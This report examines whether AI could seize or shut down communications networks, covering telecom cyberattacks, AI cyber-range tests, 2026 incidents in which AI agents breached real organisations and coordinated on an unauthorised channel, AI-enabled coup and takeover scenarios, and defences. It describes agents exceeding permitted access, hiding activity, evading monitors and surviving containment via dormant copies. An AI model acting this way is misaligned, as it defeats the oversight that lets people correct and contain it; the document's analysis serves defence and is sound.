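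Censorship failed for a few days too. People shared videos of the fire and the first protests faster than censors could remove them, and altered the clips to get past automatic filters. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no forbidden words for the software to detect. Those with VPNs sent pictures to Li Ying, a Chinese artist in Italy, who posted them on Twitter for others in China to see. Lockdowns had also given people in many cities the same grievance at the same time, so they needed little persuasion to protest.

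Police were much more successful at preventing a second weekend of protest. They filled the places where people had gathered and stopped passers-by to search their phones for VPNs and foreign apps. Ryan and colleagues note that officers visited even protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with police during the protests. The New York Times described one man who had worn a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket on the way home. Police told him the next day that his phone had been in the area.

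His case shows why the arrests are hard to attribute to AI. Police could have found him using an operator's location records and a register of SIM cards, which is how Myanmar's junta found people without an advanced surveillance system. Facial recognition probably helped identify others, and software can search such records faster, but no published figures break down the arrests by method. Large numbers of officers on the streets could also have ended the protests.

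On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid-19 restrictions. The protests may have hastened the decision, though the virus was already spreading out of control and the restrictions were damaging the economy. The government did not meet the calls for Xi's resignation, but conceding the main demand also left people with less reason to protest again.

### Local protests before and after 2022

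In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou tried to stop a protest more directly, by restricting people's movements. Thousands of people had lost access to savings in rural banks in Henan province, and some planned to travel to Zhengzhou to complain. Officials turned the Covid-19 health codes of 1,317 depositors red, which barred them from trains and public places although they weren't infected.

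The scheme required no AI, only a database and an app that everyone had to carry. It worked briefly, but the depositors compared their codes online and the story caused national outrage. The authorities punished five officials. On 10 July a crowd of depositors protested outside a bank in Zhengzhou until men in plain clothes attacked them. The authorities then began repaying the smaller depositors.

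The August 2025 protests in Jiangyou, in Sichuan province, tested newer tools. Residents were angry at how officials had handled a violent case of teenage bullying captured in a video posted online. Police beat protesters and took them away. The China Media Project, a research group, reports that censors quickly removed videos from social media and that Weibo was blocking searches about the incident by 5 August.

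The group's researchers then asked several chatbots about the Jiangyou police. Two immediately refused to answer. DeepSeek's chatbot began to describe the protests, then the whole answer disappeared. Baidu's gave what looked like a prepared statement that the claim of police beatings was false. Companies have to give regulators a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it every week, which helps explain how chatbots could respond to a new event so quickly.

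The censorship still had gaps. People wrote "soy sauce", which sounds like Jiangyou in Chinese. Two of the chatbots that understood the pun gave some information about the bullying. ByteDance's chatbot also discussed it, but advised users to talk about something else. By then, residents had filled the streets. The controls were better suited to keeping people in other cities from learning about the protest than to stopping neighbours from joining it.

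Small protests remain common. The China Dissent Monitor, a project of Freedom House, counted about 1,400 acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2025, roughly 45% more than a year earlier. Most were about issues such as unpaid wages, unfinished homes and seized land. The count depends on what people manage to publish, so better monitoring by the project could account for part of the rise. The estimate by Beraja and colleagues suggests that the number might have been even higher without AI. These disputes rarely merge into a national movement, but that was also true before police had facial recognition. The sociologist Sun Liping estimated that there were 180,000 protests and similar "mass incidents" in 2010.

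## Cyberattacks on telephone companies and AI agents inside real networks

China's government can order operators and platforms to install its censorship and surveillance systems. A foreign state, a faction planning a coup or an AI system acting for itself lacks that authority and would have to break into the operators' computers. Human hackers have done this several times, and in 2026 AI agents also broke into real networks.

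Intruders have spied on telephone companies' customers and broken their networks. Lasting control is much harder, because the intruders would have to spend weeks or months deciding who could communicate while the company's engineers tried to remove them.

### Kyivstar, December 2023

On 12 December 2023, a cyberattack took down the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, disrupting service for about 24 million users, according to The Moscow Times (2024). The outage also affected air-raid alerts, payment terminals and cash machines, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russian hackers infiltrated Kyivstar networks since at least May 2023*.

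Illia Vitiuk, the head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, said the hackers had wiped thousands of virtual servers and PCs, according to Insurance Journal. He said they had destroyed Kyivstar's core, the central systems that recognise customers and connect their calls. The company denied that the attack had destroyed any computers or servers, EMEA Tribune reports. The two sides may partly have disagreed about what counts as "destroyed", because a wiped machine works again once someone reinstalls its software.

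Vitiuk thought the hackers belonged to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit. They had been inside Kyivstar's network since at least May and probably had full access from November. The Kyiv Independent's *SBU cybersecurity chief* reports that they could probably see users' personal data, but Kyivstar disputed this.

The hackers stayed hidden for about seven months, but Kyivstar restored service nationwide within eight days of their open attack. They tried to do more damage during the recovery but failed to stop it. They never chose which customers could make calls, so the attack is an example of disruption and probably surveillance, but not of lasting control.

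Many customers bought SIM cards from rival operators, so anyone who wanted to stop Ukrainians from organising would have had to bring down those operators at the same time. Vitiuk said the army was little affected because it didn't rely on commercial networks.

Still, eight days could be long enough for a coup. Poland's planners wanted public telephones off for only a few hours while the police made arrests, and Kapp's attempt to rule Germany lasted about four days. But Kyivstar's attackers had no police in Kyiv to take advantage of the outage.

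### Viasat, February 2022

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's army. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service, though most users did not. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* notes that 5,800 wind turbines in Germany also malfunctioned. Their operators could no longer control them remotely.

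The intruders had reached the part of the network Viasat used for management, according to Aerospace America. From there they disabled customers' modems. BTW Media reports that Viasat saw no impact on the satellite itself or its ground infrastructure.

Viasat then had to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems, so recovery depended partly on how many it had and how fast it could deliver them. The attackers couldn't use the disabled modems either, so they had destroyed a means of communication rather than taken control of it.

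The attack's military effect is uncertain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first said it caused a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later said the army had used the service mainly as a backup for landlines.

### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several of the country's largest telephone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine American operators as victims. China denied involvement.

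The hackers, who were foreign spies, copied the call and message records of more than a million people, many of them in the Washington area. They listened to the calls or read the texts of a much smaller number, including people connected with both presidential campaigns. They also got into the systems that phone companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps for American investigators, and this access helped their spying.

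Customers kept their service, which was to the hackers' advantage. Officials said in December 2024 that they couldn't be sure the companies had removed the hackers. AT&T and Verizon said later that month that their networks were clear.

The Salt Typhoon attacks show that outsiders can spy on telephone companies for many months. The companies' records would be very useful against a resistance movement, as Telenor's were to Myanmar's junta, but someone would still have to make the arrests. American agencies advised people to use encrypted messaging apps, though these don't hide a phone's location from the telephone company.

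The intrusions don't show that the hackers could have controlled the networks. Some of their access might have let them cause outages, but doing so would have alerted every operator and probably ended the spying.

### How AI agents perform on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

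A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos version also took over a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.

TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so people can run it on their own computers and Moonshot can't cut them off.

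The Last Ones was much easier to attack than a defended network. AISI gave the models access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. If an agent made no mistakes but defenders had a 5% chance of stopping it at each of the 32 steps, it would finish about 19% of attempts (0.95³²). It would finish 72% if the chance were 1% per step, and 3% if it were 10%.

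AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with better security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, while an older model failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

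GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row, but it may not always succeed. A model with a 78% success rate would do the same in about one of every 20 sets of 12 attempts. The result still surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That cost would hardly limit a government or a criminal gang.

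Zero Energy had software that blocked suspicious activity, but no security team. AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections and the models' own safeguards against hacking. A configuration error also let the models reach protected systems sooner than intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results gave no evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team". But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

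Tests with defenders give more mixed results. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded in 41–100% of attempts on undefended networks, depending on the setting, but in 0–55% once the researchers added AI defenders. The agents in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) performed inconsistently from run to run, set off decoys and left warning signs for defenders. Both studies predate the Astra models, which might do better.

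The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test of 18 models on a defended network by the consultancy Booz Allen. Only Mythos broke in without a stolen password. But a model ranked 15th performed about as well as Mythos once Booz Allen connected it to software that gave it hacking tools and kept it on task. A ranking of models alone may therefore understate what attackers can do. Booz Allen sells a product for stopping AI attacks, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them.

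These tests mainly measure whether a model can enter a network and spread through it. AISI counted a Zero Energy run as a success when the model recovered a secret that gave it administrative control of the research systems. The model didn't have to keep that control afterward, and the network didn't belong to a telephone company.

### AI agents that broke into real organisations

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported the next month in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought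 they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then acted to contain them. The attack lasted about three days, and OpenAI took another week to identify its source.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the incidents went back to April, and harmful code from one model ran on 15 systems.

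AISI had a similar problem. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that agents given internet access during a cyber test took sustained action against real people in a small number of runs. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls, and by 1 October it could resume most of its testing.

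In these cases, agents got into systems that their developers or testers hadn't meant them to access. None took over a telephone network, and the agents were running in tests that the developers or AISI could halt once they understood what was happening.

An attack on a European telephone company, reported in November 2026, is closer to the problem of controlling communications. In *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, Mascellino (2026) describes an AI agent that spent more than two weeks attacking the company and 13 organisations that used its data centres. A person chose the target and put three computers off limits, then mostly sent short messages such as "Go on". When security software blocked the agent's methods, the agent found others without being told to.

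The security firm Malbear Labs discovered the campaign because the attacker had left the agent's files unprotected online. The agent reported that it had reached subscribers' billing records and millions of patient records. Malbear didn't say whether it had checked these claims with the victims. The files are good evidence that an agent working with little supervision broke into an operator, but weaker evidence of how much data it could access. No one has reported a resulting outage.

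Engadget reports that a hack it describes as AI-powered took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days, but doesn't explain how much of the hacking AI did.

### How far operators let AI run their networks

An agent that already manages an operator's network would not need to break in. Operators call a network that can configure and repair itself "autonomous". TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, rates networks from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 5, where the network runs itself in all circumstances. At Level 4, software can in many situations analyse a problem, choose a response and carry it out, while people set its goals and handle exceptions.

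The American operator Verizon is aiming for Level 4. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Verizon is installing a control system nationwide to run AI programs that manage its radio network. Verizon has already used such programs in a live network to steer traffic and adjust the areas that masts cover. It plans to test programs that find faulty masts and explain the cause.

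Vodafone Germany plans to use AI to analyse network disruptions and develop solutions, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (7-13 Nov 2026)*. The company will cut about 2,300 jobs over two financial years as it automates work across the business, including sales and customer service. If network engineers are among those cut, fewer people will know how to run the network by hand, and fewer will be able to refuse an order to shut it down.

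Much network automation consists of narrow programs that adjust antennas or balance traffic, and many can change only a few settings. A program that can move customers between masts may have no access to the operator's core network, so these announcements don't mean that a language model can turn off a country's telephones.

It is hard to tell how much authority operators have given their software. They often rate themselves on the TM Forum scale, usually for one task or part of the network at a time. A company could reach Level 4 for repairing radio faults and still require an engineer to approve any change to its core network. Operators generally don't publish which actions need approval, and no independent survey has established how common approval rules are.

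Approval can also become a formality. Someone who has to approve 500 changes in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each. Requiring approval only for actions that could cut off many customers would leave more time to check them. If someone also tracked the combined effect of smaller changes, an agent couldn't get a shutdown through by splitting it up.

### Holding a network against its engineers

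A simple calculation shows why lasting control is harder than disruption. Suppose attackers knock out a share a of an operator's working equipment each day, and engineers repair a share r of the broken equipment. The share out of service eventually settles at

a / (a + r)

If attackers knock out 5% of the working equipment each day and engineers repair 20% of the broken equipment, the share out of service settles at only 20%. To keep 80% out of service against the same repair rate, the attackers would have to knock out 80% of the working equipment every day. The first attack on Kyivstar was enormous, but the attackers couldn't repeat it once the engineers knew about them.

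AI could raise a by finding new ways into networks faster than people can close them, and raise r by helping engineers find intruders and rebuild systems. The tests with AI defenders suggest that the increase in r could be large, though they measured whether an attack succeeded, not how long a telephone company took to recover.

Engineers can repair a network only if they can reach it. On 8 July 2022 a faulty update at Rogers, a Canadian operator, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. The engineers' remote access depended on the failed network, so staff had to travel to the equipment. Many engineers couldn't phone one another because their phones also used Rogers. The company later decided to build a separate network for managing its systems.

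An intruder could cause the same trouble deliberately. A separate management network, phones from another operator and written instructions for restarting equipment by hand would help engineers recover. Spare parts would help too, since Viasat's customers had to wait for replacement modems. The NCSC also advises organisations to keep tested backups and rehearse their response. An old backup may be safer than a recent one. Kyivstar's intruders had been inside its network for months, so a copy from November could have preserved their access.

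Disconnecting infected equipment can stop an attack from spreading, but it also cuts off customers. Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, said at the time that the company had physically switched off its network to keep the enemy out. If an attacker wanted to cut off communications, such a shutdown would help them do it. The NCSC therefore recommends preparing to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. An operator might, for example, keep emergency calls on separate equipment. Proposals to shut down the internet to stop a rogue AI have the same problem on a far larger scale.

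Disconnecting the attacker would spare the customers. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that powerful AI systems run on many computers, so unplugging one won't shut them down. OpenAI now has an AI monitor that alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted them more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

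Such monitors can miss attacks. Anthropic tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor never caught half of them and reliably caught only eight. A developer's monitor also can't stop someone who has downloaded a model and runs it elsewhere, so the telephone company would then have to remove the intruder from its own network.

Attackers who also command soldiers could keep engineers from reaching the broken equipment. If the engineers in the earlier example could repair only 1.25% of it a day, attackers who knocked out 5% of the working equipment a day would eventually keep 80% of all the equipment out of service. An AI-enabled coup might combine hacking with force in this way, but hackers alone have not yet kept a national operator offline for long.

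## Scenarios in which advanced AI controls communications

Researchers have described two scenarios in which more capable AI could lead to a seizure of power and control over a country's networks. In an AI-enabled coup, people use AI to seize power, while in an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for their own goals. Both scenarios involve technology that doesn't exist yet. They also mainly concern armies and governments, so applying them to telephone networks takes some inference.

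### AI in place of people who might refuse

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI will become able to do these people's jobs, and that a leader may be able to make the AI obey him rather than the law. If so, he could seize power with hardly any supporters, and a strike against him might achieve little.

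Past coups support the claim that rulers depend on people who can refuse, but the number of people a ruler needs varies greatly with the task. Poland's government needed about 5,000 people to cut off the telephones, and Iran's could stop most foreign traffic at one gateway, so AI can't save a ruler much labour in shutting down communications. AI could make more difference to eavesdropping, censorship and running a network day to day, which need many willing workers for as long as the ruler stays in power.

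Davidson and colleagues assume that AI surpasses top human experts at strategic planning, persuasion, public administration and hacking, and that robots can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. They estimate that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. They acknowledge that these capabilities were far beyond the AI of April 2025. Models have since become much better at hacking, but no army has replaced its soldiers with robots.

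AI could probably replace the engineers in a control room more easily than most of the operator's other technical staff, because they already work through screens. An AI agent in their place might carry out a shutdown order without stalling or leaking it. Technicians who drive out to repair masts and splice cables are harder to replace, but a strike by them would take effect slowly. Suppose 0.5% of working masts fail each day and nobody repairs them. After a month, far longer than the four days or so that Kapp's government lasted, 86% of the masts would still work (0.995³⁰). A ruler whose AI ran the control room could therefore probably hold out much longer against a technicians' strike than a ruler today could against a walkout by the engineers.

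AI could also remove the shortage of listeners that frustrated Poland's security chiefs. If people in a country made 50 million five-minute phone calls a day, they would produce about 4.2 million hours of speech. Listening to it all would take about 520,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If software could transcribe and assess an hour of speech for 10 cents, covering every call would cost about $420,000 a day. The system would have to understand the language well and not raise too many false alarms, but it wouldn't have to be superhuman. It wouldn't work on end-to-end encrypted calls unless the authorities controlled the phones.

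Informers can gain people's trust, which listening equipment can't do. AI could pose as thousands of sympathisers in private chat groups, where Myanmar's police had to use human informers. It would be much less useful against a few friends who meet in person without their phones. The fear of fake sympathisers might do more damage than the fakes themselves, since organisers who suspect every stranger will struggle to recruit.

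### Would the AI obey?

The claim about loyalty is less certain than the claim about jobs. Forethought expects developers to face pressure to make AI follow laws and ethical rules, particularly AI for armies and governments, but it also gives reasons why this might fail. In one scenario, military officials hurriedly buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the law and the head of state conflict.

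AI could also have a secret loyalty. A chief executive whose AI workers obeyed him could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones. In a fictional example, the US military ends up with drones, tanks and communication networks that all secretly answer to the head of a government AI project. Researchers have already made models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Davidson and colleagues say deception in current systems is basic and easy to discover, but they fear auditors with weaker AI than the developer's might miss a more sophisticated version.

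Poland's telecom workers could each resist by doing their job a little badly, whereas copies of one model will probably respond to the same order in much the same way. They might all obey a plotter, or all refuse on the night of the coup. The plotter could reduce the risk of refusal by testing the order in a simulation, though the tests might leave evidence.

A ruler who controlled the networks would still need someone to make arrests and shoot. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about fully autonomous weapons for this reason, and they note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Software will probably be able to monitor a whole population before robots can police one. In the meantime, a ruler with near-total surveillance could still fall if his soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, as soldiers in Bangladesh did.

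### Persuading officers that a coup has won

AI might also help plotters when the soldiers are human. Forethought describes a military in which most personnel get strategic advice from the same AI system. The plotters hack the system and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would be what Singh calls "making a fact", with each officer hearing it privately from a source he trusts.

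The officer in the earlier example joined a coup once he thought its chance of success was above about 52%. Suppose he starts at 20% and uses an AI adviser that is right nine times out of ten, whether a coup is going to succeed or fail. If it tells him that the coup will succeed, his estimate should become

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

and he joins. But suppose he also has an adviser from another company, with an equally good record, which tells him that the coup will fail. The two reports cancel out, his estimate returns to 20%, and he stays loyal. This works only if the plotters haven't hacked both.

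Officers who knew that someone could hack the AI adviser would trust it less, and they might also distrust genuine messages. President Erdoğan's video call during the 2016 coup attempt showed soldiers that he was free, but the call would have been weaker evidence if the plotters had been able to fake such a video in seconds. AI could therefore make it harder for a legitimate government to show that it is still in charge.

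### Karnofsky's argument about numbers

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is the best-known short argument that AI could take over without being much cleverer than people. He leaves aside why AI systems would want to do this, and assumes that they have roughly human abilities, that people run huge numbers of them, and that they coordinate against humans.

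The numbers are this large because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. In a simplified example, suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million copies, equal to perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

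An AI workforce of that size would far outnumber the engineers who defend telephone networks. However, its size would help only where it can access the equipment. A million agents can search for software flaws faster than ten can, but they can't replace a burnt-out power supply or log in to equipment that isn't connected to a network.

Karnofsky thinks the AI systems could protect themselves from being unplugged by recruiting or blackmailing people into renting servers for them, or by appearing to still do their normal work. They might then infiltrate computers around the world until they could disable or control most other people's equipment. The 2026 incidents make it more plausible that AI systems could hide their activity, since OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were responsible. But those agents hadn't secured any servers that OpenAI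 couldn't switch off.

The assumption about coordination is harder to accept. Karnofsky compares the AI systems to a population that avoids hopeless isolated revolts and waits for a chance to act together. If so, they face the same problem as protesters in the threshold model. A system that acts too early exposes itself, so each needs good reason to expect the others to join. Developers could make coordination harder by monitoring or cutting the channels between systems, much as governments do to their opponents. Copies of the same model might need fewer messages, because each could guess what the others would do from what it would do itself. Models from different companies would have less basis for such guesses.

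### What an AI could do with seized satellites

Satellites are an attractive target for an AI with no soldiers or robots. About 15,800 active satellites were in orbit in May 2026, and many run on old software that engineers can't easily replace. An AI that broke into the ground stations of ten or fifteen commercial operators might gain some control over hundreds or even thousands of satellites.

An advanced AI that controlled navigation satellites could use them to cause a lot of disruption. Mobile masts often take the time from these satellites, and in some networks all the masts have to agree to within one to three microseconds, so false time signals could interfere with phone calls. But many organisations keep backup clocks. If a mast's clock drifts by 0.1 microseconds an hour, the mast can run for 30 hours before it is three microseconds out, which gives engineers some time to find another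 source. Other backups might take days or weeks to come into use.

Lasting control through satellites would be much harder. Satellites carry less than 5% of global communications, so an AI that seized them all would leave the rest untouched. It could take over television channels or release embarrassing surveillance pictures at a chosen moment, but governments and armies authenticate their most important messages, and most people could switch to services that use cables. Ships, remote areas, and countries with few undersea cables would be much more exposed. Satellites alone could therefore give an AI temporary control in a few places and some power to blackmail governments.

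However, the 5% figure understates how much satellites matter to a resistance movement. In Iran, Starlink carried evidence out of the country when almost nothing else could. An AI or a ruler that already controlled ground networks would gain much more from seizing satellites, because doing so would close one of the last ways around a shutdown.

### Shutting down the global internet

Governments might want to cut communications to stop an AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper published by the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) concludes that the United States would face formidable obstacles if it tried to shut down the global internet quickly and on its own.

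An AI system could try to cut off communications by making the largest international networks withdraw their routes. If they all did so at once, nearly the whole internet would probably become unreachable. But many of the companies that run these networks are outside the United States, and monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically.

The United States would have more influence over the top level of the Domain Name System. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations have their headquarters in the United States. But the servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other networks store the same information. Most lookups would fail only after about a day. People and machines that knew a site's numerical address could still reach it.

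Physical disconnection would last longer but take far more work. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites, domestic links and the private networks of big technology companies would carry some of the remaining traffic.

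### Would an AI face the same obstacles?

Vermeer doesn't consider an AI that wants to shut down the internet, but his paper supports some inferences about one. An AI would have to break into a foreign company rather than use legal authority over it, and would still need to succeed at many organisations at about the same time. If it had a 90% chance of success against each of the 12 organisations that run the root servers, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed against all of them only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). At 99%, it would succeed 89% of the time. Stored copies of the address records would delay the effects of an outage, whoever caused it.

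People might be easier to cut off than an AI. Vermeer doubts that the loss of the lookup system would stop a capable AI, because it could use numerical addresses or build new routes through equipment it controlled. Few protesters could do either, so a partial shutdown that failed to contain an AI could still keep people from organising. An AI or a ruler trying to suppress resistance in one country also wouldn't need to shut down the world's internet, because seizing a gateway like Iran's would have much of the same effect there.

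An AI spread across many data centres would have reasons to keep the network running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. It could survive locally with only some of these. A copy in a single data centre could keep working without the internet, but it couldn't direct distant robots or share what it had learned with copies elsewhere.

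An AI that controlled communications would depend on people until robots could do all the repairs. Those people need networks to order parts, move fuel and get paid, so an AI that cut everyone off might shut down its own suppliers within weeks. If it had factories and robots that could maintain themselves, it could withstand a general shutdown, but by then protesters would pose less of a threat to it.

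An AI would have good reason to prefer an allowlist to a total shutdown, because an allowlist would block all traffic except the AI's own and its suppliers'. Iran and Russia have shown that this is technically possible, though the AI would have to control filtering equipment in many countries and keep engineers from removing it. A ruler who depended on AI would also have reason to avoid a total shutdown, which would cut off the cameras and phones that supply the AI with information.

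### Officials who can't trust their phones

RAND has also tested how American officials might respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that was run four times, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former officials and the rest analysts, played members of the US National Security Council.

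The players first learned that an unknown attacker had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. They wanted to prepare for war if China was responsible, but if a rogue AI was, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread. They couldn't easily do both, so an AI that concealed its role, or made the attack look Chinese, could set its potential opponents against each other without disrupting their communications.

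A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories. They now wanted to work with companies, foreign governments and the public. In one run, they pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telephone and internet equipment, so they would need another way to talk that they could trust. They also didn't know which systems to switch off first.

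This put the government in much the same position as a resistance movement, because its members had to agree on a plan while an opponent might be reading, altering or blocking their messages. Plans agreed beforehand would help, as they did for the march on Dhaka.

RAND's exercise is evidence of which capabilities experienced people would find missing in such an attack. Many of the players thought current capabilities would be inadequate, and that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so widely. The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the AI's success into the scenario.

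### If defenders have AI too

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and then kills everyone. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI rapidly growing powers but leaves everyone else's defences much as they are. In his view, defenders would also use AI to protect computers, resist persuasion and guard against biological weapons.

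The earlier calculation about repairs shows that his argument depends on AI speeding up attacks more than repairs. If AI doubled both the rate at which attackers knocked out equipment and the rate at which engineers repaired it, the share out of service wouldn't change. Physical access to the equipment helps defenders, but attackers can choose when to strike.

Buterin accepts that his defences depend, among other things, on local authorities running their own physical security and on no single AI controlling them all. His critics reply that protecting networks isn't enough, because France, for example, might keep its telephones and power stations safe from hacking and still lose to a robot army built in the United States and China. Such an army would be decisive, so the disagreement is partly about whether one AI could gain control of most of the world's weapons before anyone objected.

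His reply is weaker against an AI-enabled coup, because a government that licenses the network operators doesn't have to hack them, and AI on a citizen's phone can't turn a phone mast back on. The AI could help people spot fake messages or find a working route through filters, provided it ran on the phone. The government could cut off AI that ran in a data centre, or put pressure on its supplier.

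Competition between AI systems could also help. Cold Takes doubts it would if the systems all had goals at odds with people's and were willing to work together. But one system might gain more by informing on the others. People could offer it a reward backed by courts and contracts, whereas systems plotting to break the law would have trouble making binding promises to one another. This would work only if people could tell a truthful informer from a lying one, which may become very hard when the informer is much more capable than they are.

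### Rules, audits and manual controls

Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. Training AI to follow the law may not be enough to prevent communications shutdowns, because many are formally legal. Egypt's shutdown in 2011 was, and an AI agent trained to obey the law might have cut off Egyptians faster than Vodafone did.

A stricter rule would have to specify which actions it prohibits. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest banning AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. A comparable rule for networks might bar an AI agent from cutting off a whole city or blocking a messaging service, and leave such decisions to several accountable people. This could be difficult in practice because engineers sometimes need to isolate equipment within minutes to stop an attack.

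Audits could look for secret loyalties before an operator installs a model. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code used to train it. They also suggest recording a digital fingerprint of the finished model, so that anyone can later check whether someone has tampered with it. But the fingerprint wouldn't change if a ruler gave the same model new instructions. An operator would need records of those instructions too, kept where the ruler couldn't delete them.

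Buying AI from several companies would keep a hidden loyalty or a hack in one system from affecting the others. This would offer little protection if the companies all build on the same underlying model, or if the same official can give orders to all of them.

Some safeguards don't depend on whether the AI behaves well. Forethought proposes that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that people control without relying on the AI's judgement. Players in the exercise by Smith and colleagues wanted manual backups for infrastructure, and some thought shutdown switches should be physically built into the equipment. On a telephone network, a switch that disconnects the AI and returns control to engineers would be much safer than one that turns off the whole network, because a ruler could use the latter against protesters. The engineers would have to practise running the network without AI,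 or the switch would leave them with a system they no longer understood.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises AI developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI might survive containment by leaving dormant copies on other devices, then return when people restored the connections. He also recommends strengthening supplies of food, medicine and power, so that officials could order an emergency shutdown without causing a disaster.

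Better backups would protect people whether an AI, a foreign army or an accident took down the networks. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes a similar case for defences that could stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm, since they would work whether the AI acted for itself or for a human plotter. But backups that make a shutdown less harmful also make it easier to order, as Iran's domestic network did.

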